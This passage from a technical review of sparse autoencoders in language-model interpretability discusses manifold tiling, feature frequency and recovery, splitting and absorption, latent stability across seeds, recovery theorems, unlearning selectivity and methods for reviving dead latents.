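A single manifold can cause the problem. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, only the most frequent feature is a manifold, and all the others are on-off with α = 0.5. When β is far below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents learns only 3 million features and uses about 97 million latents on the manifold. Setting β to 0.05 reproduces these numbers. With the latents split this way, adding another to the manifold reduces the loss about as much as adding one for the feature ranked 3 millionth.

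The simulation assumes that extra latents on the manifold keep bringing gains at the same rate up to nearly 100 million latents. The slow gains that the same researchers measured on artificial manifolds extend only to about 10,000 latents, so the 3 million figure illustrates a risk and should not be used as an estimate for any real dictionary.

### Whether real dictionaries are in this situation

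Michaud and colleagues say they do not know. The answer depends on α and β, and nobody has measured either one directly in a language model.

Their best evidence on β comes from SAEs trained on artificial spheres. When every point was the same distance from the centre, the SAEs could tile some of the higher-dimensional spheres with at least 10,000 latents without the loss levelling off, and β was about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. The same happened with JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own learned threshold.

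A likely reason is that a fixed threshold cannot pick out a narrow region when a feature's strength varies. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 fires within about 26 degrees of its direction for points at distance 1 from the origin, within about 63 degrees at distance 2, and never at distance 0.5. Michaud and colleagues think varying strength is more realistic, since real features can be weakly or strongly present. They say this result is probably the strongest argument against harmful tiling.

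The estimates of α are weaker. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fired, and found that firing rates fell with rank to the power −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other. They suggest this means α is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. However, their model defines the slope as −(1+α), so the measured slopes would put α between −0.43 and −0.26. With a negative α, γ would be below 1 for any positive β, which would favour rare features.

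The slopes are still hard to interpret. They cover only latents ranked 100th to 10,000th, and the decline must steepen eventually if the number of features is very large. Tiling would also flatten the curve by replacing one frequent feature with many less frequent latents, so a shallow slope could be a sign of tiling, which the researchers are trying to rule out.

They also suggest an estimate they call highly speculative, based on how quickly language models improve as they grow. If that rate reflects how often different features are useful, α could be between 0.07 and 0.34. The table shows how much these estimates matter when a dictionary grows a hundredfold, using the formula for *D* and the β of 0.05 from the hollow spheres.

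| Basis for the estimate of α | α | Growth in features found |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scaling, lower figure | 0.07 | 92-fold |
| Language-model scaling, higher figure | 0.34 | 37-fold |
| Published reading of the Gemma Scope slopes | 0.5 to 0.7 | 25-fold to 17-fold |

Even when β is below α, the effect of tiling can be mild. At α = 0.07, tiling would reduce the growth in the number of features a dictionary learns by less than a tenth.

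Tiling should also be detectable, because latents that divide up a small manifold point in similar directions. Michaud and colleagues looked for such latents in Gemma Scope SAEs from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and found few. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. They examined one SAE with about 262,000 latents closely and found that each of these neighbours was dead on more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not tiling anything. An SAE trained on an image model had many more close neighbours, but these could be duplicates.

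This is some evidence against extensive tiling of simple curves. It is weaker evidence about manifolds with many dimensions, where thousands of latents can spread out without being close to one another.

Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs represent manifolds with a mix of two strategies. Groups of latents covered a manifold together, but many of those latents also responded preferentially to particular values, and several often represented overlapping parts of the manifold. The researchers call this dilution. It suggests that continuous concepts use more latents than they need, but the experiments did not count the rare features left out as a result.

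In a larger survey, *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) also found evidence that geometry matters. They analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Reconstruction improved much faster with dictionary size in some layers than in others. The shape of a layer's activations, including the number of dimensions they locally varied in, predicted this rate better than the layer's depth did. In a separate experiment on 150 artificial manifolds, the number of dimensions governed this rate.

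In the allocation model, geometry sets the rate of improvement only when β is below α. The survey is therefore a reason to take harmful tiling seriously, but it is far from showing that tiling happens. Feature frequencies may also differ between layers and vary with the geometry. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes that could be compared across the whole model. Zaher and colleagues measured the shape of all the activations in a layer, while β describes individual features. They also measured reconstruction, which can improve even when an SAE learns no new features.

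### Do latents go to the most frequent features?

Artificial data allows a more direct test because the experimenter sets every feature's frequency. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features, as the allocation model predicts, but how many they recovered depended heavily on the type of SAE.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues measured how a dictionary divides its latents between common and rare features. They made 800 features in 20 dimensions and sorted them into ten groups of 80. Each sample used eight features from a single group. The most common group was drawn ten times as often as the rarest. When they trained a TopK SAE with 80 latents, the number of latents matched to a group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4, which implies about 38 latents for the most common group and one or two for the rarest. Features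 in common groups also had closer matches.

The on-off version of the allocation model predicts that all 80 latents will go to the most common group, because that group contains exactly 80 features and each is more frequent than any feature in another group. If each group instead behaved like one manifold, the power would be 1/(1+β), which is less than 1. The rare groups did better than the on-off model predicts but worse than the manifold model predicts.

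The matches in this experiment are not very reliable, though, and some of the latents counted for the rare groups may have matched by chance. With 800 features in 20 dimensions, even a random direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.67 with the closest feature. In a version with equally frequent features, the matched pairs averaged only about 0.74.

Song and colleagues also tried a much longer tail of 400,000 features in 50,000 groups. With dictionaries of 80 or 160 latents, a latent's frequency had little to do with whether a second training run found a similar one. With 10,000 latents, the relationship was strong, and a wide range of moderately common groups had reproducible latents. This fits the idea that larger dictionaries learn progressively rarer features.

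The experiment provides much less evidence about the rarest groups, because the training set had only 100,000 samples. At the stated frequencies, about 40,000 of the 50,000 groups would appear less than once on average. A dictionary cannot learn a group that never appears in its training data, however many latents it has.

In the same paper, Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on a real language model, Pythia-160M. They repeated the training from several random starting points, paired the latents from separate runs and compared their directions.

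| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Latents that fire rarely are less reproducible. Those in the lowest band would have fired only about 50 to 1,200 times over the 500 million training tokens, so they had few examples to learn from. Part of the trend may also come from how the latents were paired. A latent with no real counterpart gets paired with whatever is left over, and because the table uses the lower frequency of the two, a rarer partner can pull the pair into a lower band.

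Reproducibility is also an imperfect measure of recovery. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 equally frequent features, its latents matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95 but agreed less between runs, at 0.77. Several good latents were possible for each feature, and different runs learned different ones. Rare latents could score low on reproducibility for a similar reason, but a shortage of latents or examples seems more likely.

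### Does each latent serve a single feature?

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, tests SAEs under conditions chosen to violate the allocation model's assumptions. It has four times as many features as the recommended dictionary has latents, and the features overlap because they share only 768 dimensions. Many form hierarchies in which a narrow feature fires only when a broader one does, and others tend to fire together.

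None of the SAEs came close to learning one clean latent per feature. The best design reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute part of the gap to latents that mix several features, which training encourages when a dictionary has too few latents.

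Training can favor a latent that mixes two features because mixing them can reduce the error. Suppose feature A has a latent and feature B does not, both have strength 1, and B is present on 30% of the tokens where A is. If A's latent points exactly along A, the average squared error on those tokens is 0.30. Adding 0.3 of B's direction to the latent lowers the error to 0.21, but the latent then no longer represents A alone.

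Mixing can preserve part of a fairly common feature that lacks its own latent, but it helps little with a rare feature unless that feature nearly always appears alongside another rare one. If B were present on only 0.1% of A's tokens, the best latent would include just 0.001 of B's direction.

SynthSAEBench is a good test of how having too few latents affects recovery, but it cannot test the effect of too few examples, because even its rarest feature appears around 100,000 times in a standard training run of 200 million samples. The published scores also do not show how recovery varies with feature frequency, and features without a latent do not lower them.

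### Does training find the best allocation?

The allocation model describes the best possible dictionary, but training may not reach it. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia trained 200 L1 SAEs on 256 features in 64 dimensions, with 256 or 512 latents each. Every SAE had at least one latent per feature, so the on-off model would predict a complete dictionary. Across all 200 SAEs, however, only 215 of a possible 51,200 features (0.42%) had a matching latent.

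The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly by using far too many latents at once. In one setting, each feature fired on one sample in 32, but the average latent fired on nearly half of all samples. More than 120 latents were therefore active at a time, enough to reconstruct a 64-dimensional activation without finding any of the true directions. Doubling the training time for one setting made almost no difference.

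We can learn little about rare features in particular from these failures, because the features in that setting were all equally common and the SAEs still missed them. In other settings, Plascencia made some features fire only when a partner feature did, which also lowered their frequency to one in 1,024. He points out that this changes both rarity and pairing, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In another 3,300 fits with a faster training method, the best settings matched 4.6% of features when none were paired in this way and 4.5% when all were. With so few matches in either case, a real effect of frequency could easily go unnoticed.

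*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows that better training can make a large difference on another set of artificial features. The experiments covered 16 combinations of feature count, from 3,072 to 12,288, and frequency distribution, from equal to strongly uneven. Ordinary SAEs did well with few features and even frequencies, but recovery dropped sharply as either the number of features or the unevenness increased.

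A TopK SAE could fail even when all features were equally frequent. The average similarity between its latents and the true features fell from 0.98 to 0.18 as the number of features rose from 3,072 to 12,288. The allocation model does not explain this drop, because every feature was equally worth learning.

Choi and colleagues trace much of the problem to the encoder, which must estimate all the latent activations in a single step. Poor estimates then lead to wrong updates to the latents' directions. Their alternative removes the encoder and searches for good activations for each sample before every update to the directions. It also discourages latents that fire together from becoming too similar. This method recovered nearly all the features in all 16 settings, including the most uneven ones.

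Recomputing the activations after training helped only when the directions were already good. It raised the activations' correlation with the true values from 0.83 to 0.98 for an L1 SAE with 3,072 features, but the correlation stayed at 0.02 for the TopK SAE with 12,288 features. The better search therefore has to be used during training.

The result suggests that ordinary SAEs miss some uncommon features that a dictionary of the same size could hold. It is uncertain how far this extends to the rare concepts in a language model, because even in the most uneven setting, the rarest features would appear roughly once in 2,000 samples, or about 500 times in the million samples that Choi and colleagues generated. The allocation model's explanation of why common features take priority also applies when there are fewer latents than features, because a better search for activations does not increase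 a rare feature's contribution to the average loss.

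## Does a larger dictionary add new concepts or divide old ones?

Larger dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet both divided old concepts and added new ones. The dictionary with about 1 million latents had one latent for San Francisco. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents with similar directions in the larger dictionaries and found two for San Francisco in the 4M dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the 34M dictionary. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes, while even the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seemed unrelated.

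These two examples come from one neighbourhood, so they do not show how often each pattern occurs. Researchers also disagree about why the changes occur. Larger dictionaries may recover more of a fixed list of the model's features, or each dictionary size may divide the activations differently.

### Splitting and absorption

The San Francisco case is an example of feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. Splitting does little harm if the narrow latents together cover the whole concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". A simple classifier detects the letter clearly better with both latents than with either alone, and a researcher can easily find the pair.

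Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another Gemma Scope SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most of these words but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's direction included a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main latent's. Since the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, it contributed roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

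Chanin and colleagues checked whether Gemma 2 2B used the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent's direction. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off one latent at a time. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, switching off the latent had almost no effect.

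The L1 penalty favors absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular features, both with strength 1. If each has a clean latent, both latents fire on the token "short" and the penalty is 2λ. If the "short" latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation alone. The sum has length √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ, and the reconstruction is still perfect. Absorption also helps a TopK SAE, because it frees one of the *k* places for another latent.

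Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 SAE on four artificial features. It recovered all four perfectly when they fired independently, but when one feature fired only in the presence of another, the SAE absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one's latent. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. In Gemma Scope, absorption was more common in SAEs with about 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and more common when fewer latents fired per token.

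A larger dictionary can therefore gain a latent for a specific concept and lose some recall on the broader one. The measured rates come only from a first-letter spelling task, so they may not apply to other kinds of concept. They are probably underestimates for that task, because the test counts a case only when none of the broad latents activate and a single other latent has by far the largest effect.

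### The case against stable units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* examines whether any dictionary size yields a unique and complete list of units that cannot be broken down further. Its main experiments use eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on GPT-2 Small.

To compare two sizes, the researchers inserted latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction error fell, the latent carried information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rose, the combined SAE contained the same information twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they instead classed a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

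By this rule, 657 latents in the SAE with 1,536 were novel compared with the SAE with 768. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The larger SAE's other 879 latents resembled latents in the smaller one. If those 879 represent the same concepts as the original 768, only 111 of the 768 extra latents divided old concepts, and the other 657 added new ones.

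The split between latents counted as novel and the rest depends on the cosine similarity cut-off. A latent that blends three perpendicular old latents equally has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each, so the rule would classify it as novel even though it contains nothing new. Such blends seem to occur, because some latents in the larger SAE closely resembled several in the smaller one.

The paper illustrates the incentive with colours and shapes. A small dictionary might have separate latents for blue and for square, both of which fire on a blue square. A larger one has room for a latent for each pairing, so only one has to fire. This lowers the sparsity penalty, as absorption does, but the dictionary has learned no new concept.

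The researchers looked for blends more widely by training a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four pieces, drawn from a set of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's pieces picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

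The pieces also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, so the paper concludes that latents in large dictionaries are often combinations of those in small ones. However, the pieces explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and some of the rest may be specific to Einstein. The model could also have a single Einstein feature whose direction happens to be close to those for science and Germany.

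Dictionaries of the same size can also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired latents across the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder directions. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

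Even after nine SAEs had been trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses concepts that another run of the same size would find.

The shared proportion fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents fired per token, but rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared a larger proportion than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be read as a list of the features the model uses.

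### The case for a fixed list of features

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues argued that this instability is compatible with a fixed list. They start from a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. Their postulate is that every activation vector is a sum

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

where the $a_i$ are $M$ fixed directions and the strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative. At most $K$ strengths are above zero for any input. The directions must also be sufficiently distinct that no combination of up to $2K$ of them nearly cancels out. This means that two different sets of $K$ features cannot produce the same vector, since subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2K$ directions that cancels.

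The first theorem shows that if the inputs combine the features in enough ways, no dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than $K$ directions at a time. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions would need at least $2K$ of them for some inputs.

Real dictionaries are much smaller than the full list and only approximate the activations. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, with the features ranked from most to least common. A dictionary of $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

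$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

for a constant $C$ that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The sum is the combined frequency of all the features ranked below $m$. As the dictionary grows, the sum shrinks, so the guarantee extends further down the list without dropping the features it already covered. Peng and colleagues have computer-checked proofs of their theorems.

The guarantee requires a dictionary that allows exactly $K$ latents to fire per input and has a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. For any two features, each must sometimes appear without the other, because nothing could separate two features that always occurred together. The strengths of the active features must also vary over their whole range in every combination.

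Without that last condition, the blue-square latent would be a serious alternative. It reconstructs blue and square perfectly if they always have equal strength when they occur together, but it leaves a squared error of about 0.25 if blue has strength 1 and square has strength 0.3.

The condition affects absorption in a similar way. Chanin and colleagues gave all their artificial features a strength of 1, so the broad latent could stay inactive without causing an error. Suppose instead "short" has strength 0.8 and "starts with S" has strength 0.5. A latent that adds the two directions equally would add 0.3 too much "starts with S" when it matched the strength of "short", and the broad latent could not subtract the excess because activations cannot be negative. None of these studies measures how freely strengths vary in a language model. The strengths of spelling features may hardly vary on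 a single word, in which case absorption would cause little error.

The guarantee is also much weaker than "the *m* most common features get latents". If frequency is inversely proportional to the square of rank, the sum is about 1/*m*, and the theorem guarantees that a dictionary of 10,000 latents will recover the top 100 features but no more, even if *C* is 1. A million latents would guarantee the top 1,000. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, as in Zipf's law, the theorem guarantees almost nothing until the dictionary is comparable in size to the full list of features. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs trained on simulated data recovered far more than the theorem guarantees.

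A third theorem covers hierarchies in which each family has one broad feature and two narrow ones. In a large enough dictionary, each of the three features has a latent that fires with it. The theorem establishes when the latents fire but not their directions, because several sets of directions can produce the same firing pattern.

### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these ideas on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search engines can use to find related texts. The researchers collected about 90 million vectors from each model and trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

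They first checked whether latents in small dictionaries persist. A latent persists if every larger dictionary has a latent whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries persisted through all five larger sizes. The table also includes results from two other sizes and from a second training run with a different seed.

| Latents | Gemini: matched in a second run | Gemini: persist in every larger size | Nemotron: persist in every larger size |
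|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) | 259 (51%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) | 2,841 (69%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) | 12,750 (39%) |

The headline figure comes from a favourable dictionary size. At 32,768 latents a much smaller share persists, although there are only two larger dictionaries in which to find a match. The figure also depends on the sparsity setting. Peng and colleagues let more latents fire per text in larger dictionaries, from 32 up to 128. When they also used 128 for the 4,096-latent dictionaries, persistence fell to 59% for Gemini and 64% for Nemotron.

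Larger dictionaries kept about as many common latents as smaller ones and added a longer tail of rare ones, so they did not simply divide the texts more finely. By contrast, in k-means, a method that sorts texts into a chosen number of groups, all the groups shrank as their number increased. In the three largest dictionaries that could be compared with a bigger one, common latents were also much more likely than rare ones to persist in it.

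For the second test, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of text. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in an SAE trained on another mixture. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most, the share that matched was at most 15% and usually close to zero. The higher SAE percentages are less impressive because eight of the ten pairs of mixtures shared at least one dataset.

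The third test used labelled hierarchies that grouped words by their first one or two letters, cities by continent and country, and species by biological classification. For each category, the researchers chose the single latent that detected it best and measured that latent's F1 on held-out examples. Average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of every hierarchy, so the largest dictionaries did not gain narrow categories at the expense of broad ones.

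In some cases, a broad latent split into narrower ones and later reappeared. The table shows how often Gemini's latent for words beginning with "a" fired on words with each of four openings.

| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, the dictionary had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each included part of the direction for "a". At 131,072 latents, it had a broad latent that covered nearly all the words and narrow latents for all four openings.

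Peng and colleagues explain this with the example of pets. A dictionary with only one latent for pets learns a blend that fires for any pet. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires for pets in general. With three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately.

But the dip in the middle disappeared when they allowed 128 latents to fire in the smaller dictionaries. The splitting may therefore come from a sparsity limit that is too tight, in which case loosening the limit could fix it without a larger dictionary. Absorption in Gemma Scope was also worse when fewer latents fired, which fits this explanation. Peng and colleagues predict that the San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet are blends with a shared component, and that the L1 penalty was too strong, but they did not test this on Sonnet.

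### What the two sets of results allow

Decomposing latents cannot settle whether a larger dictionary adds new concepts or divides old ones, because a decomposition can be accurate without showing which set of directions the model uses. The meta-SAE expressed latents from a large dictionary as combinations of broader ones like those in small dictionaries. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, expressing latents from small dictionaries as combinations of those in their largest. For example, a latent related to "transform" in the 4,096-latent dictionary became a mixture of latents for the word itself, the Transformers films and toys, and electrical transformers, among others. But they treated the largest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for the true features, which assumes part of what they want to show.

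The results on random seeds conflict less than they seem to, because as dictionaries grow, the share of latents that reappear across seeds falls while the number rises. In the Gemini experiments, going from 4,096 to 32,768 latents cut the share from 87% to 54% and increased the number fivefold. This is consistent with the recovery principle, since the part of the list it guarantees can grow while becoming a smaller fraction of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose's description of SAEs as diverging with scale is true of the share of latents that reappear.

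In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed, and checked how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of them, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Training on up to 10 billion tokens lowered the 10% figure only to about 8%.

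The stable latents carried most of the useful information. Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents because they fire less often. Unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments.

As a group, however, the unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, which had fewer dimensions than the region the stable latents filled. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run learns different directions within this shared region. They reproduced the effect with 80 artificial features spread through 32 dimensions and another 20 confined to a single plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared almost every time, while those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

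Features crowded into a plane violate Peng and colleagues' postulate, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Both sides could therefore be right about different parts of the same model. Most of the common features may have distinct directions that any good dictionary finds, while other regions have no unique set of directions to recover. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that crowding explains every unstable latent.

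This is weak evidence for relying on rare latents. Under the recovery principle, a dictionary recovers the most common features first, and the latents that persist or reappear tend to be common. Even the unstable latents in GPT-2 fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, or about one in 560. The concepts near the frequency threshold in Sonnet's dictionaries were thousands of times rarer.

### From embedding models to text generators

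Dictionaries trained on models that generate text seem to have a large stable core of latents, as those trained on embedding models do. In GPT-2, this core appears across seeds, and the stitching experiments found many similar latents in dictionaries of neighbouring sizes. But none of these studies tests whether latents in a text generator persist through a long series of larger dictionaries, or whether a broad latent lost to splitting comes back. In Gemma Scope, absorption was still increasing between 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Peng and colleagues describe studying the activations inside generative models as a natural next step.

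We might expect differences because an embedding summarizes what a text is about, while a generating model's activations also help predict the next token, so they carry details such as spelling, grammar and position in a list. Absorption and instability both occur among spelling features.

Concepts are also more frequent when each sample is a whole text. A concept that occurs once in 10,000 tokens, at scattered places, appears in about 1% of texts that are 100 tokens long. It would therefore be in about one of every 100 samples for an SAE trained on embeddings, but one of every 10,000 for an SAE trained on individual tokens. Success with 131,072 latents on embeddings therefore doesn't show how many latents an SAE would need to recover equally rare concepts from a text generator.

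### When a larger dictionary does not help

A practical test in text-generating models gave mixed results. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, from November 2026, used SAEs to make models forget particular fictional authors. The researchers taught four models facts about fictional authors, then weakened the latents that fired more strongly on the author to be forgotten than on the others. Their selectivity score is the increase in the model's loss on the forgotten author divided by the increase on the authors it should remember, so higher is better.

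| Model | Selectivity with about 4,000 latents | Selectivity with about 64,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped the two largest models a great deal but made GPT-2 Small slightly worse. The researchers suggest that wider SAEs help only when the model has separate structures for them to find. As the dictionary grew, the latents most specific to the forgotten author overlapped more with those active on other authors in GPT-2 Small, but this overlap fell by about half in GPT-2 Medium and Large.

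The larger size of GPT-2 Small's dictionaries relative to the model does not alone explain why its results differed from GPT-2 Large's. GPT-2 Small's selectivity was already declining at 8,000 latents, about 11 times the length of its activation vector, while GPT-2 Large's improved sharply at 16,000 latents, about 13 times the length of its activation vector.

Sparsity is another possible cause, because using the same L1 penalty weight for every dictionary size does not keep the number of active latents the same. If Peng and colleagues are right that this number must suit the model, some of these dictionaries may have been too sparse or not sparse enough, and the experiment would not have compared size alone.

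## Why do latents die, and does this keep rare concepts out?

Adding latents to a dictionary helps only if they fire, and ordinary training can leave most of them dead, meaning that they never fire. Training adjusts only the latents that fire, so one that stops firing on all text usually stays dead. Researchers can now keep almost every latent alive in many language-model SAEs. This recovers wasted capacity and lets a dictionary recover rarer concepts, but only rarer by a limited factor. The usual test for dead latents also doesn't distinguish a useless latent from a good one whose concept hardly ever occurs.

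### Why a silent latent stays silent

During training, an SAE repeatedly works out how a small change in each of its numbers would alter the loss, and moves each number in the direction that helps. These rates of change are the gradient. Let $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$ be the encoder's sum for latent $i$, before ReLU sets negative values to zero. For the reconstruction error, the gradients for the latent's direction and its encoder weights are

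$$\frac{\partial \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\,(x-\hat{x}), \qquad \frac{\partial \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\partial w_i} = -2\,[z_i>0]\,\big(d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})\big)\,x$$

The bracket equals 1 if $z_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise. When $z_i$ is negative, the activation $f_i$ is zero and both gradients vanish. The L1 penalty on that latent is also zero, so it gives no gradient either.

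In the toy example with activation (2, 3.4, 3.7), two latents fired and left an error of (0, 0.4, −0.3). The third latent had the direction (0, −0.8, 0.6) and a sum of −0.5. If its direction and encoder weights were both reversed, it would fire at 0.5 and remove the error completely. Training does not push the latent toward this change, because no small change to the latent would make it fire.

A latent is normally inactive on most tokens. With an L0 of 64 and 8,192 latents, the average latent is inactive on more than 99% of them. A latent is dead if it is inactive on every token. In a TopK SAE, this can happen even to a latent with positive sums, if those sums are never among the *k* largest.

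Bricken and colleagues found that the number of dead latents depended on the optimizer, the method that turns gradients into updates. It also seemed to rise with high learning rates, small batches, repetitive data and long training. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) describe a related problem with Adam, an optimizer that uses running averages of past gradients. These averages go out of date while a latent is inactive, so if it then fires briefly, it can receive an oversized update that makes it inactive again. A latent for a rare concept is inactive for nearly all of training, so it may be especially prone to this, but Simon and colleagues did not test that.

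### Replacing dead latents

Bricken and colleagues periodically replaced dead latents with new ones, a method they call resampling:

1. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps, find the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activations.
2. Measure the SAE's loss on a random sample of 819,200 activations.
3. For each dead latent, pick one activation from the sample, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
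4. Scale that activation to length 1 and use it as the latent's new direction.
5. Point the encoder weights the same way, with a fifth of the average length of the live latents' weights, and set the offset to zero.
6. Clear the optimizer's running averages for the numbers that changed.

Squaring the loss steers new latents towards activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. An activation with three times the usual loss is nine times as likely to be picked. The new latent starts with small encoder weights, so it is weak at first and disturbs the others less. Resampling produced more interpretable latents and a lower loss than leaving dead latents alone or giving them random weights. It also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training break down.

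The method can do little for very rare concepts. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens has about a 56% chance of appearing in a sample of 819,200, and one that occurs once in a billion has less than a 0.1% chance. If a concept does not appear in the sample, no new latent can start from it, however badly the SAE reconstructs it.

### Giving dead latents a gradient

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) introduced ghost gradients, which train dead latents without replacing them. For dead latents only, the method uses an exponential instead of ReLU, so their activations are positive even when the encoder's sum is negative. It then trains a second reconstruction, built from the dead latents, to match the live latents' reconstruction error. A sum of −1 gives an activation of 0.37, which is enough to learn from, but a sum of −20 gives only 0.000000002.

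The Anthropic team later reported on its research website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that a bug in its code had applied ghost gradients to every latent at the start of training, which had improved the training loss. A subsequent recipe on the site dropped both resampling and ghost gradients because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. But about two-thirds of the latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were dead.

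Gao and colleagues used two other remedies. The first is to initialize each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, so that the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder. The two can drift apart during training. This initialization probably helps because each latent then fires on activations that its direction can help reconstruct. If the weights and direction started out unrelated, the latent would often add something irrelevant to the reconstruction, and training would push its activation down.

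Their second remedy, the auxiliary loss, trains dead latents to rebuild the remaining error. At each step, the method computes the normal reconstruction and the error $e = x - \hat{x}$. It takes the dead latents with the largest encoder sums and uses them to make a prediction $\hat{e}$ of that error. The full loss for a TopK SAE is then

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert^2$$

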